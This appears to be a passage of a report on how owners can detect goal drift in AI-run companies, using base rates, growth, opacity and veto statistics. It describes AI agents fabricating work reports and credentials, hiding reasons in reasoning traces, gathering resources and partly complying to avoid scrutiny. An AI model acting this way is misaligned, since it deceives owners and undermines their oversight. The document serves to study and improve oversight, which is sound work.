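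Small samples add uncertainty. If an indicator flagged 12 of 15 built cases, its sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 93%. This uncertainty affects precision only modestly. With a base rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 7%, precision would be between 7% and 12% across that interval. The uncertainty matters much more to an owner who relies on the absence of a flag, because an indicator with 55% sensitivity would miss nearly half of all drifted organizations.

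Artificially constructed cases of drift are most useful for rejecting indicators. An indicator that doesn't flag simulated agents openly ignoring their brief is unlikely to catch subtler drift. Success on constructed cases is weaker evidence than failure, and overseers should treat a score of 80% as optimistic until they have real cases to compare it with.

### Borrowed rates, expert judgement and estimation without known truth

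Overseers could use rates from human fraud, such as those in the Kelley School's example. This assumes that AI-run organizations drift about as often as human managers cheat, and that drift leaves similar signs in the accounts. Both assumptions are doubtful, because fraud requires intent to deceive and drift does not, and because many companies may share one model. The 40% false-positive rate probably transfers most easily, since honest growth looks much the same in the accounts whoever manages the company, though AI-run companies may grow faster.

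Another option is to ask experts for a range of plausible rates and how confident they are in it. This assumes they have good judgement on a question where they have never learned whether they were right. Audits can then update their estimates but may not settle disagreements. Suppose one expert is as confident in a base rate of 5% as if she had seen 5 drifted organizations in 100, and another is as confident in 1% as if he had seen 1 in 100. If perfectly accurate audits of 200 more organizations find no drift, their estimates fall to 5 in 300 (1.7%) and 1 in 300 (0.3%), which still differ by a factor of five.

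Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two imperfect medical tests can reveal their own error rates even if nobody knows which patients are ill. The method needs two groups with different base rates. Suppose overseers apply a growth indicator and a veto indicator to 2,000 organizations whose agents spend freely and 2,000 whose agents need approval:

| Flags raised | Agents spend freely | Agents need approval |
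|---|---|---|
| Both | 200 | 29 |
| Growth only | 280 | 199 |
| Vetoes only | 120 | 93 |
| Neither | 1,400 | 1,679 |

Each column has a fixed total, so it supplies three independent numbers, and the table supplies six. There are also six unknowns: two base rates, two sensitivities and two false-positive rates. Solving the equations gives base rates of 20% and 2%. The growth indicator has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and the veto indicator has 60% and 5%. (A mirror-image solution swaps the drifted and loyal organizations. Overseers can discard it if they are confident that drift makes flags more likely.)

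The method assumes that each indicator has the same error rates in both groups, which fails if companies whose agents spend freely also grow faster for reasons unrelated to drift. It also assumes that, among organizations of the same true status, a flag from one indicator doesn't make a flag from the other more likely. A common cause such as efficiency can break that assumption. The equations can reveal a hidden class of organizations that tend to raise both flags, but not what its members have in common. If 20% of the first group and 2% of the second were exceptionally efficient, and no organization had drifted, the table could look the same.

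## Fast growth and heavy reinvestment

Of the parts company's four signs, growth and reinvestment are the easiest to measure because both appear in its ordinary accounts. Overseers watch them because a drifted organization would have a reason to gather resources whatever its new goal was.

### Resources help with almost any goal

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted the tendency. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. He argued that space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess, so a powerful enough robot would try to steal them unless its designers were very careful.

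Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. Even a modest final goal may not remove the incentive to pursue such intermediate goals. An agent built to make 32 paperclips could finish them and then use more resources to count them again and again. It would keep counting as long as using the extra resources had no downside that mattered to it and it had nothing better to do.

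This makes growth an attractive indicator, since the overseer does not have to guess which wrong goal an organization has adopted. But "almost any goal" includes the goals owners set. A loyal company whose owners tell it to create value also seeks more capital, as Skyfall's plan to double a business's revenue illustrates.

The value of a growth flag therefore depends on the organization's instructions. The indicator in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 80% and a likelihood ratio of 8. If it flags 60% of loyal companies whose owners have ordered them to grow, the ratio falls to 1.3, and a flag raises the probability of drift only from 1% to 1.3%. If it flags only 2% of loyal AI-run government offices with fixed budgets, the ratio is 40, and a flag raises the probability from 1% to 29%. These rates are invented, but it is hard to dispute that growth is more suspicious in an organization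 that was not told to grow.

It is also uncertain how many drifted organizations would grow. Bostrom himself noted that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to do so, or that compete with others of similar power. A parts reseller, for example, has competitors. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds that some goals limit growth directly, such as the goal of using as few resources as possible. Drift can also simply waste a company's money, as it did when the customer-service agent approved improper refunds.

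Gallow disputes the thesis in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper in decision theory. He concludes that if an agent's desires are chosen at random, we should not think its choices more likely than not to help it acquire resources. One reply is that his models leave out the relevant kind of action, which is improving one's position now to pursue one's goals later. The reply seems persuasive for companies, since money is useful mainly for what it can buy later. But neither side has measured how often real organizations behave this way.

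### Empire-building in human companies

Human managers can also engage in empire-building, which means growing an organization beyond the size that best serves its owners because the managers benefit from its size. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) argues that managers do this because growth puts more resources under their control, their pay tends to rise with sales, and new posts let them reward subordinates with promotions. AI agents have no salaries or careers, so their motive would have to come from the general usefulness of resources or from a badly specified target.

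Jensen's argument is about free cash flow, which he defined as the cash left after a company has funded every project with a positive net present value, that is, every project whose future cash, discounted at the cost of capital, is worth more than the project costs. The cost of capital is what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Once a company has run out of such projects, its owners would do better to take the remaining cash and invest it themselves, but managers may prefer to keep it. A company that funds projects with its own cash also avoids scrutiny from the lenders and investors it would otherwise have to persuade.

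Accountants usually define free cash flow differently, as operating cash flow minus capital spending. By that measure, the parts company's free cash flow is $200,000, because it earned $4.2 million and reinvested $4 million. But if none of its projects beat the cost of capital, its free cash flow in Jensen's sense is the full $4.2 million. An empire-building company can therefore report almost no free cash flow because it has already spent the money on poor projects.

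Jensen's main evidence came from American oil companies. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s and left the companies with large amounts of cash, while falling consumption and rising costs meant the industry needed to shrink. The companies kept exploring, although estimates of the present value they got back for each dollar spent on exploration and development ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about, such as Vydec, an office equipment maker acquired by Exxon.

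Between 1975 and 1981, stock prices usually fell when oil companies announced increases in exploration spending, according to a study by McConnell and Muscarella that Jensen cites. But the same study found that prices rose when industrial companies announced more investment. Investors apparently did not regard heavy investment as a bad sign in itself.

Titman, Wei and Xie (2004), in *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, found that companies that had substantially increased their capital investment later had lower stock returns than a benchmark. The effect was stronger among companies with high cash flows and little debt, whose managers have the most freedom to spend. It was statistically significant only in periods when hostile takeovers were less common. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them, so the threat discourages waste.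 Titman and colleagues see the results as consistent with investors underreacting to signs of empire-building.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. When a company's cost of capital falls, more projects become worthwhile and it invests more. A low cost of capital also means that investors expect low returns, so low returns should follow heavy investment even if nobody wastes anything. The cost of capital explains less well why the effect varied with takeovers. Companies that invest heavily in research, however, have tended to earn higher returns afterwards.

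The conditions under which the effect appears may be more useful to overseers than the effect itself, because an average shortfall across many companies is weak evidence about any one of them. A company with plenty of cash, few debts and no prospect of a takeover lacks several ordinary checks on its spending. The parts company has the cash, and nobody can buy it without its three owners' consent, so most of the checking falls to the owners.

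### Amazon's long period of low profit

Amazon would have set off an alarm for growth and reinvestment during much of its history. It had 614 employees in 1997 and directly employed 1.3 million people when it wrote its 2020 shareholder letter. Fortune's *In defense of Amazon* (2013) put the company's total net income since its founding at $1.9 billion. As late as 2022, Amazon's operating margin was only 2.4% on revenue of $514 billion.

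The profits eventually came. For 2024, Amazon reported operating income of $68.6 billion on revenue of $638 billion, a margin of 10.8%. Its revenue had been $89 billion ten years earlier. Over the same decade, annual revenue at AWS, the division that rents out computing power, rose from $4.6 billion to $108 billion.

Three years after its commercial launch, AWS had an annual revenue run rate of only $58 million. At a 2014 planning review, a senior leader asked to hear again why Amazon was in that business, according to the company's letter for 2025. An outside overseer who saw an online retailer buying computers to rent out might well have asked the same question.

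However, Bezos (2005), then chief executive, reminded shareholders that Amazon had promised in its first letter to them, in 1997, to put the present value of future cash flows ahead of how its accounts looked. Amazon also promised in that letter, which a host reads aloud on The Investor's Podcast's *Jeff Bezos Shareholder Letters*, to explain bold decisions, as far as competition allowed, so that shareholders could judge them. Low reported profit was therefore consistent with the stated plan.

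Amazon shows that a false positive on growth and reinvestment can last for more than a decade, but not how common such cases are. People remember Amazon because its investments paid off, while many other companies have made similar promises and lost the money.

### The value of the parts company's $4 million

The parts company's sales could grow by the same amount whether it invests well or badly. Suppose its $4 million brings in another $10 million of annual sales, and its owners could earn 10% on their money elsewhere at similar risk. The new capital might earn 20% a year if the agents buy stock that sells at a good margin, but 4% if they fill shelves with slow-moving parts and discount them heavily.

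A steady annual income that continues indefinitely is worth the income divided by the cost of capital. At a 20% return, the $4 million earns $800,000 a year, which is worth $8 million. At 4%, it earns $160,000, which is worth $1.6 million, so the owners have lost $2.4 million of value.

Suppose also that the company had previously invested $14 million, which now produces the whole of its $4.2 million operating cash flow, a return of 30%:

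| | New capital earns 20% | New capital earns 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue after the investment | $50 million | $50 million |
| Revenue growth | 25% | 25% |
| Added cash per year | $800,000 | $160,000 |
| Value of the $4 million once invested | $8 million | $1.6 million |
| Return on all $18 million of capital | 28% | 24% |

Revenue can't distinguish the two cases. The return on all capital hardly does better, since both figures are far above 10%.

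Growing profits don't guarantee that a business is worth funding either. Amazon's shareholder letter for 2004 describes an imaginary entrepreneur with a $160 million machine that transports people quickly. Sales and earnings grow as the entrepreneur buys more machines. But at a 12% cost of capital, the cash from each machine is worth less than its price, so the business isn't worth funding at any growth rate.

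### Tests of how the money is used

The most direct financial test is the return on the newest capital, which overseers calculate by dividing the extra annual cash from recent investments by the amount invested. They leave out older investments because high returns on those can hide poor returns on new ones. In Jensen's oil industry example, the average productivity of resources was rising while the productivity of additional resources fell, so profits were high when the industry should have been shrinking. For the parts company, the return on new capital is 20% in one case and 4% in the other, while the average return is 28% and 24%, respectively.

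Separating the cash generated by new investments from the cash generated by existing ones is harder in practice. A new warehouse may speed up orders from an old one, and a price rise in the same year may make both look better than they are. If the agents do the bookkeeping, they also decide which costs belong to which project.

A more serious problem is that a high return shows competence, not loyalty. An organization that wanted resources for its own purposes would also want to earn 20%, and a loyal but incompetent one might earn 4%. The test detects waste, which can be a symptom of drift, but it would miss a company that invests very well and never intends to pay its owners the proceeds.

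Judging the return also requires an estimate of what the owners could earn elsewhere. If the new capital earned 11%, it would be worth $4.4 million at a 10% cost of capital and about $3.7 million at 12%. The investment would look worthwhile in the first case and wasteful in the second. The three owners may not agree on the estimate, since one might have a better use for the money than the others. The comparison is convincing only when the two figures are far apart, as 4% and 10% are.

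Overseers can also look for spending on capacity that no stated goal needs. If the parts company bought a large computing cluster, the owners could reasonably ask what it had to do with spare parts, even if it earned a good return. Asking this can therefore catch some competent drift that a return test would miss. But Amazon's early spending on AWS could have failed this test, and an organization with a goal as vague as "create value" can justify nearly any purchase. Bostrom points out that an agent could use surplus resources for backup systems and defences, which a careful company also buys.

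Owners can test obedience more directly by asking for cash. The parts company's owners might ask for $1 million and see whether the company pays. A flat refusal would be strong evidence of drift, because a loyal company should pay even if its agents first argue that the money would be better spent in the business.

Payment is much weaker evidence of loyalty. A drifted organization might hand over $1 million to avoid closer attention and keep control of the rest. Jensen similarly noted that managers can promise a permanent dividend increase and later cut it. He thought it was more binding for a company to borrow money and pay it to its owners, because lenders can take the company to bankruptcy court if it misses its payments. But debt can bankrupt a loyal company after one bad year, and Jensen expected it to be less useful for fast-growing companies with very profitable projects and no free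 cash flow.

Asking for cash as a test can cost the owners money, and it costs them most when the company is investing well and they least need the test. If new capital earns 20%, the $1 million would have been worth $2 million inside the parts company, so the owners lose $1 million of value by taking it out. If new capital earns 4%, they gain $600,000.

The absence of regular payouts is weak evidence of drift in a young company. According to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, a paper on Jensen's influence, public stock markets are dominated by companies that have reached the mature stage, at which they distribute cash. Overseers who treated those companies' payout rates as normal would wrongly suspect many firms that are at an earlier stage.

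### Projects that take years to pay

Projects with long horizons can fail return tests for years. According to Amazon's letter for 2025, AWS pays for land, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them, and its data centers last more than 30 years. When capital spending grows much faster than revenue, it reduces free cash flow even if every data center is a good investment. Some projects take longer. When Amazon wrote the letter, it had spent seven years building a satellite network that had not yet launched commercially.

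Fast growth makes the distortion worse. A company might have projects that earn nothing for three years and then 30% a year indefinitely. At a 10% cost of capital, each $4 million it invests is worth about $9 million, so these projects are even better than the parts company's 20% ones. But if the company doubles the amount it invests every year, then after several years about seven eighths of all the money it has ever invested is less than three years old and earns nothing. The remaining eighth earns 30%, so the return on all its capital is just under 4%. The company appears to be wasting its owners' money even though its investments are excellent. Its newest capital looks even worse, with a return of zero.

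Waiting eventually shows whether a given project pays off, but by then a drifted company may have spent several more years' worth of cash, so overseers need earlier evidence. Customer commitments can provide it because they come from outside the company and before the returns, although a customer may still fail to pay. Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026 and told shareholders that customers had already made commitments covering a substantial portion of the AWS share. OpenAI alone had committed more than $100 billion.

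The parts company's owners could ask the agents to write down, before spending, what each investment should achieve and by when. For a new warehouse, the record might state how much of the stock should have sold after six months and at what margin. The agents could choose easy targets, so the owners would need to compare the targets with other resellers' results. If the agents postponed the payoff date every time it approached, the owners would have a reason to stop funding the project, though loyal companies also have projects that run late.

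## Opacity from complexity and opacity from concealment

The parts company's accounts show how fast it grows and how much it reinvests, but not why its agents decide as they do. The owners can now reconstruct the reasons for only 30% of the decisions they sample. Opacity of this kind is a plausible indicator of drift, though it also has innocent causes. Principals would probably correct a drifted organization's decisions if they understood them, so they probably can't see drift that lasts.

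### Where opacity comes from

Some decisions are opaque because they are complex. The agents may set the price of a brake pad using stock levels, delivery times and rivals' prices for hundreds of related parts, and an accurate explanation of that price could run to several pages. Game-playing AI programs have also made strong moves that experts could not explain at the time.

Other decisions are opaque because nobody has done the work of explaining them. If the parts company made 100 decisions a month when it was small and makes 2,000 now, the owners could lose track of most of them even if each one is simple.

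In cases of concealment, someone gains from the lack of an explanation, but that person may still be loyal to the principals. The investment firm Renaissance kept its methods from competitors, for example, and the parts company has good reason not to publish what it pays suppliers. *When Transparency Backfires* (Aoyagi and Sato, 2026) describes a model in which a fund manager's deliberate obfuscation benefits her investors, because full transparency would make her worry about her reputation and trade too riskily. This is a theoretical result, so it isn't clear how often real funds work this way. Concealment matters for drift when information is hidden from the principals, who, unlike rivals, are entitled to see the supplier prices.

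Fabrication by AI agents is another source of opacity. According to Rock-Torcivia, the agent serving as chief technology officer at the app start-up HurumoAI reported in detail that mobile performance was up 40% when no development work had taken place. Another agent invented a Stanford degree for itself and a seven-figure investment in the company. In Feltman's interview for Scientific American, *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, the founder, Evan Ratliff, said that agents would phone him unprompted to describe work they had never done. He put the share of made-up statements at 10%, but this was an offhand estimate.

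If each statement in an explanation independently has a 10% chance of being invented, an explanation with ten statements has a 65% chance of containing at least one invention. The owners of the parts company may therefore be wrong about some of the 30% of decisions they think they have reconstructed. Fluent reports could make this worse. Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp concluded that readable company reports may lead investors to rely on them too much and neglect outside information (summarized in American Accounting Association, 2017).

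Fabrication isn't necessarily concealment. Ratliff said his agents tended to make things up when they didn't know what was going on. The inventions described above all made the company or its staff look better. Concealment could explain this, but so could language models imitating how start-ups talk about themselves.

### Annual reports and poor earnings

Accounting researchers have spent years trying to separate complexity from concealment in human companies. Their usual measure of complex language is the Fog index:

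Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 25% long words scores 18, which conventionally counts as unreadable. The index is crude. For example, it treats "alternator" as a complex word, although anyone who sells spare parts knows the word.

Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, found that companies with lower earnings write longer annual reports with higher scores on the Fog index, a measure of reading difficulty. Li's 2006 draft covers 55,719 reports filed between 1994 and 2004. Their average score was 19.4, compared with 15.2 for a month of Wall Street Journal editorials.

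The link between Fog scores and current earnings was statistically significant but too small to be of much use in identifying loss-making companies. After adjustment for size, age, volatility and other features, loss-making companies scored only 0.16 higher than profitable ones, while the standard deviation across all reports was about 1.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 10% of profitable companies would flag about 12% of loss-making ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

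Li found a larger effect on persistence, which measures how far this year's earnings carry over into later years. Profits were less persistent at companies whose reports were harder to read. The effect was about as large as that of accruals, which accountants already treat as a warning sign. Accruals are the part of earnings that a company has not received in cash.

Li suggested that managers write obscurely to hide that good profits won't last. He acknowledged that bad news might be harder to explain, so he looked at companies whose managers held many unexercised stock options and would gain from delaying bad news. The link between high Fog scores and short-lived profits was stronger at those companies, as the concealment explanation predicts.

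Other results fit that explanation less well. Fog had no clear relation to how long losses lasted, even though managers also have reason to hide lasting losses. Companies with low earnings used more self-references and more words such as "except", both of which psychologists have associated with telling the truth. Fog also didn't predict later stock returns, so investors apparently weren't fooled, and Li called the benefit to managers a puzzle. Siano and Wysocki later found in *Primacy of Numbers* that the prevalence of numbers in a text largely accounts for the links earlier studies found between readability and economic outcomes.

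### Separating the two in managers' speech

Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, found a way to estimate how much complexity a business requires. They studied earnings calls, in which managers present quarterly results and then take questions from analysts. Analysts want information and have little reason to speak obscurely, so their language provides a benchmark. The study covered 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011, according to a summary by Arnold (2018), also titled *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*. It had four steps:

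1. Bushee and colleagues calculated the Fog of the managers' prepared remarks, the managers' answers and the analysts' speech.
2. They fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the managers' Fog from the analysts' Fog and from features of the business such as its size, debt, acquisitions and research spending.
3. They treated the predicted Fog as information and the remainder, actual Fog minus predicted Fog, as obfuscation.
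4. They compared both parts with information asymmetry, the extent to which some investors know more than others. Their measure was how far a stock's price moves for a given amount of trading.

For example, if a manager's speech has a Fog score of 18 and the regression predicts 15, the remainder is 3. If another manager also scores 18 but the regression predicts 18 for that manager's business, the remainder is zero.

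Predicted Fog was associated with lower information asymmetry, and the remainder with higher asymmetry. Total Fog was hard to interpret because it was associated with higher asymmetry in prepared remarks but lower asymmetry in answers. *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity* (Bushee and Huang, 2024) applied the method to future performance. In the working-paper version, which covers almost 30,000 calls, a high remainder tended to precede lower earnings growth the next year, and high predicted Fog tended to precede higher growth.

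"Obfuscation" is a strong name for the remainder, which includes anything the regression leaves out, such as a business difficulty that none of the variables captures. A manager's habitual wordiness can't be the whole explanation, since the results held when Bushee and colleagues compared calls by the same manager. But because the remainders average zero by construction, many calls would have a positive remainder even if every manager were honest. The regression can therefore only rank calls by suspicion, not measure how much concealment there is.

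The method also misses people who use plain language to hide things. *Formal and Informal Language in Earnings Conference Calls* links managers' informal speech to lower later earnings and concludes that managers use it to obscure bad news.

### The same method in an AI-run organization

The owners of the parts company could adapt this method. A reviewer would record how many minutes they need to reconstruct each sampled decision. An outside expert, or an agent built on a different developer's model, would then receive the same facts, make its own choice and explain it. The time the reviewer needs to follow this second explanation would be the benchmark, as the analysts' speech was on the earnings calls. A regression could also include features of the decision, such as the number of suppliers and contracts involved.

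Suppose two decisions each take an hour to reconstruct. One is a delivery schedule for 40 suppliers, and the expert's schedule takes 55 minutes to follow. The other is the choice of a single warehouse, and the expert's choice takes 10 minutes to follow. If the owners use the benchmark alone as the prediction, the remainder is 5 minutes for the schedule and 50 minutes for the warehouse, so they should look at the warehouse first.

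The owners could test whether the remainder is meaningful by writing down forecasts of the company's cash, stock and payments for the next month. If their forecasts are worst in the areas with large remainders, then unexplained complexity is associated with poorly informed owners.

The benchmark may be unfair to a skilful agent, because if the expert finds a simpler but worse solution, the agent's better one will look like concealment. The opposite error, missing real concealment, can occur when agents obscure every decision equally. If the regression uses only the parts company's own recent decisions, its residuals will average zero even then. The owners would need to compare those decisions with ones from other companies, or from the period when they could still reconstruct 80% of their own company's decisions.

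### Enron's partnerships

Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, is a harder case because its complexity had business explanations and also hid losses. It formed about 3,500 domestic and offshore entities, 441 of them in the Cayman Islands, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*.

*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) examined Enron's partnerships for the company's board. Many of them relied on special purpose entities. Accounting rules let a company keep such an entity's debts off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and kept an investment worth at least 3% of its assets at risk.

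One of the partnerships, JEDI, was a real $500 million joint venture with California's public pension fund. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out the fund's share so that the fund would invest in a larger partnership. Without a new partner, Enron would have had to put JEDI's debt on its balance sheet, so it helped an employee, Michael Kopper, form a partnership called Chewco, which bought the share. Powers and colleagues found that Enron's original accounting for Chewco was clearly wrong, and Enron had to restate several years of results.

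Enron used other entities to make it appear that an outside party would cover the losses on its investments. Only Enron had a substantial stake in that party, so the losses would still fall largely on Enron. Powers and colleagues believed that these transactions inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters.

Adjusting for business complexity in a regression could have made much of Enron's opacity look legitimate, because managers choose a company's debts, acquisitions and financing. An AI-run company could likewise set up 40 subsidiaries and then truthfully say that they make its accounts hard to follow. The owners should therefore ask why the structure exists and who pays if an investment loses money. Enron's managers could have answered the second question honestly in a few words, despite the company's complexity.

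Enron disclosed that the partnerships existed, but the board's investigators called its disclosures "obtuse", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had planned to take part in Chewco himself, but he put Kopper in charge after Enron's lawyers told him his involvement would have to be disclosed, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported. The account of the two men's motives is incomplete because they largely or entirely declined to be interviewed, and the investigators couldn't compel them.

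### Questions that tell the sources apart

Each source of opacity should leave a different pattern:

| Source | Concentrated where disclosure would hurt? | Shrinks when owners pay for explanations? | Do separate explanations agree? | Do explanations predict later decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard matter | Only if those matters are also hard | Somewhat | Mostly | Mostly |
| Nobody paid | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
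| Concealment | Yes | Not on sensitive matters | Only on points agreed beforehand | Poorly on sensitive matters |
| Fabrication | Not necessarily | No | No, unless agents share a memory | No |

Fastow's substitution of Kopper is a clear example of selective opacity, since he changed the arrangement just when he risked having to disclose it. Li's result on stock options also suggests, less directly, that people obscure more when they have more to gain.

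Suppose the parts company's owners sample 200 decisions and can't reconstruct 140 of them. Forty of the 200 concern matters that would embarrass the agents, such as missed targets and payments to suppliers chosen without competing quotes. If the decisions the owners can't reconstruct were spread evenly, about 28 of them would be among those 40. If 38 are, and the other 102 are among the remaining 160, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand samples.

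The gap could still have an innocent cause, because a missed target often follows a messy dispute that is hard to explain. The owners should compare these decisions with equally messy ones that embarrass nobody, and should decide which matters count as embarrassing before looking at the results.

Selective opacity is probably less common than general opacity but better evidence of drift. Suppose, using invented rates, that general opacity appears in 70% of drifted companies and 50% of loyal, fast-growing ones. Finding it would raise the probability of drift from 1% to only 1.4%. If selective opacity appears in 40% of drifted companies and 5% of loyal ones, finding it would raise the probability from 1% to 7.5%. Checking for selective opacity would still miss many drifted companies, including those whose agents think they have nothing to hide.

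The owners could pick half of the coming month's decisions at random and pay for a proper explanation of each. If they can then reconstruct 75% of those decisions but still only 30% of the others, most of the opacity existed because nobody had paid for explanations. The remaining opacity could come from the difficulty of the decisions or from concealment.

The money has to go to someone who answers to the owners. Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and related partnerships, and Andersen was heavily involved in deciding how to account for them. The money also has to pay for checking, since AI agents can easily produce a detailed but false account. At HurumoAI, Ratliff found that being the only human executive created more work for him because he constantly had to verify what the agents told him.

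The owners could ask two agents that worked on a decision to explain it without communicating with each other. Agreement is the strongest evidence of truthfulness when the details are hard to guess, such as which supplier the agents rejected and at what price. If two truthful accounts match on such a detail 95% of the time and two invented accounts match 50% of the time, one match multiplies the odds that the accounts are truthful by 1.9. Five independent matches multiply the odds by about 25.

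Comparing the agents' accounts fails if the agents share a memory. At HurumoAI, an agent's memory permanently stored a fabricated claim, which the agent later recalled as true. Two agents that read the same false record would agree on every detail, and the ratio would fall to about one. Bank statements and delivery notes from outside the company are better evidence. Agents can also disagree innocently when each saw only part of the work.

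An explanation that gives the real reason for a decision should help the owners predict what the agents will do when circumstances change. For example, the agents might say that they hold three months' stock of a part because the supplier takes 12 weeks to deliver. If the supplier cuts the delivery time to two weeks, the stock should fall. If the stock doesn't fall, the explanation was wrong or left something out. The owners should write the prediction down beforehand and check whether it is more accurate than assuming that nothing will change.

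The same test can help with reasoning traces, the working notes that many AI models write before they act. A trace can be unreadable without any attempt to hide something, because training that rewards only the final result gives the model no incentive to keep its notes clear. Training could also make a trace selectively incomplete. If a developer penalized traces that mentioned forbidden conduct, the model might learn to stop mentioning the conduct while continuing it. The trace would then omit exactly the information that would be damaging to disclose, which would matter to the owners even if nobody had intended to conceal anything.

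Overseers can test a trace by rerunning the decision with one fact changed, and they don't need to settle the question of intent first. Suppose an agent's notes justify choosing a supplier by its price and delivery time, but don't mention that the supplier also offers the agents free computing. If the agent switches suppliers when the overseers remove that offer from the file, and reliably switches back when they restore it, the notes left out a reason the owners would have wanted to know.

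## Fewer vetoes from the humans in charge

The owners of the parts company used to veto 12% of the agents' proposals and now veto 1%. A veto is their most direct way to stop a decision they dislike, so the fall could mean that they are losing control of the company. It could also mean that the agents have learned what the owners want.

### What a veto rate measures

Owners veto a bad proposal only if they notice what is wrong with it and then decide to act. The veto rate is therefore a product:

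veto rate = share of proposals the owners would object to if they understood them × chance that they notice × chance that they act

At 12%, the three numbers might have been 0.15, 0.9 and 0.9. Several changes could have brought the rate down to 1%:

| | Objectionable share | Chance of noticing | Chance of acting | Veto rate | Objectionable proposals that go through, per 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
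| Before | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 12% | 57 |
| Better proposals | 0.0125 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1% | 5 |
| Blinder owners | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.9 | 1% | 280 |
| Owners who notice but let it pass | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.075 | 1% | 280 |
| Better proposals and blinder owners | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.9 | 1% | 80 |

The owners would cast about 20 vetoes per 2,000 proposals in each of the last four rows, so they can't tell from the veto rate whether 5 or 280 objectionable proposals are going through.

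Owners may let a bad proposal pass because a veto causes delay, or because they expect the agents to come back with something similar. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies a request, and treats this as often desirable. But if the user objected to the aim and not just the particular step, one refusal does little to stop the agent from pursuing it.

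The formula leaves out mistaken vetoes. Some of the original 12% may have been good proposals that nervous owners blocked, and the company would be better off without those vetoes.

The veto rate also depends on what the agents submit. Suppose they used to send the owners 100 large orders a month, and the owners vetoed 12. If the agents now also send 1,100 small routine orders a month that nobody minds, the owners still veto 12 orders, but the veto rate falls from 12% to 1%.

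### A court that almost never refuses

People can also object without casting a veto. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the government's applications to conduct surveillance for foreign intelligence. Federal agencies made 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, and the judges denied eleven, according to Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*

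In letters to Congress, Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, explained that approval rates above 99% were misleading because they covered only final applications (Walton, 2013). The government normally submits a near-final draft a week earlier. A court lawyer questions the government about the draft and lists its weaknesses for the judge. After learning which way the judge is leaning, the government can add information, accept tighter conditions or drop the application. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted.

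The national-security site Lawfare reports that the court received 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance in all of 2013, denied none and modified 34. Its "veto rate" was therefore zero counting only denials, 2% counting those modifications, and perhaps 24% counting changes at any stage, if Walton's three months were typical.

The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted in CIO, called the 24.4% figure "practically useless" without a better sense of what the court was pushing back on, and he doubted that it pushed very hard. Walton acknowledged that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be a judgment call. The total could include cases where a judge shortened an authorization as well as cases where a judge asked for a few more facts.

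The informal exchanges also drew suspicion. Walton wrote that court staff might meet government lawyers as often as two or three times a week. KBIA (2013), a public radio station, said critics could accuse the court of working too closely with those lawyers.

Low refusal rates may be normal when a decision-maker hears only one side. *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (2021) describes how the court ordinarily hears only the government, and Clarke found similarly lopsided results in other one-sided proceedings. Walton noted that judges refused only 5 of 13,593 applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012. The parts company's owners are in a similar position because they hear about each proposal from the agents who want it approved.

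The owners could keep better statistics by saving the first version of every proposal and recording whether they approved, amended or vetoed it, or the agents withdrew it. If they now veto 1% of proposals, amend 8% and talk the agents out of another 3%, they still object to 12%. To find out whether their objections achieve anything, they would have to read the amendments.

### Whether users' trust in coding agents is earned

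The best data on how people supervise AI agents come from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

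But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also interprets the data as a change in how people oversee the agent rather than a loss of oversight.

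The main evidence that this trust was earned comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Fewer objectionable choices by the agent would produce this pattern.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded. A doubled success rate can still be low. If it rose from 20% to 40%, most of the hardest tasks would still fail. The figures also can't show whether staff were missing errors they would have caught in August.

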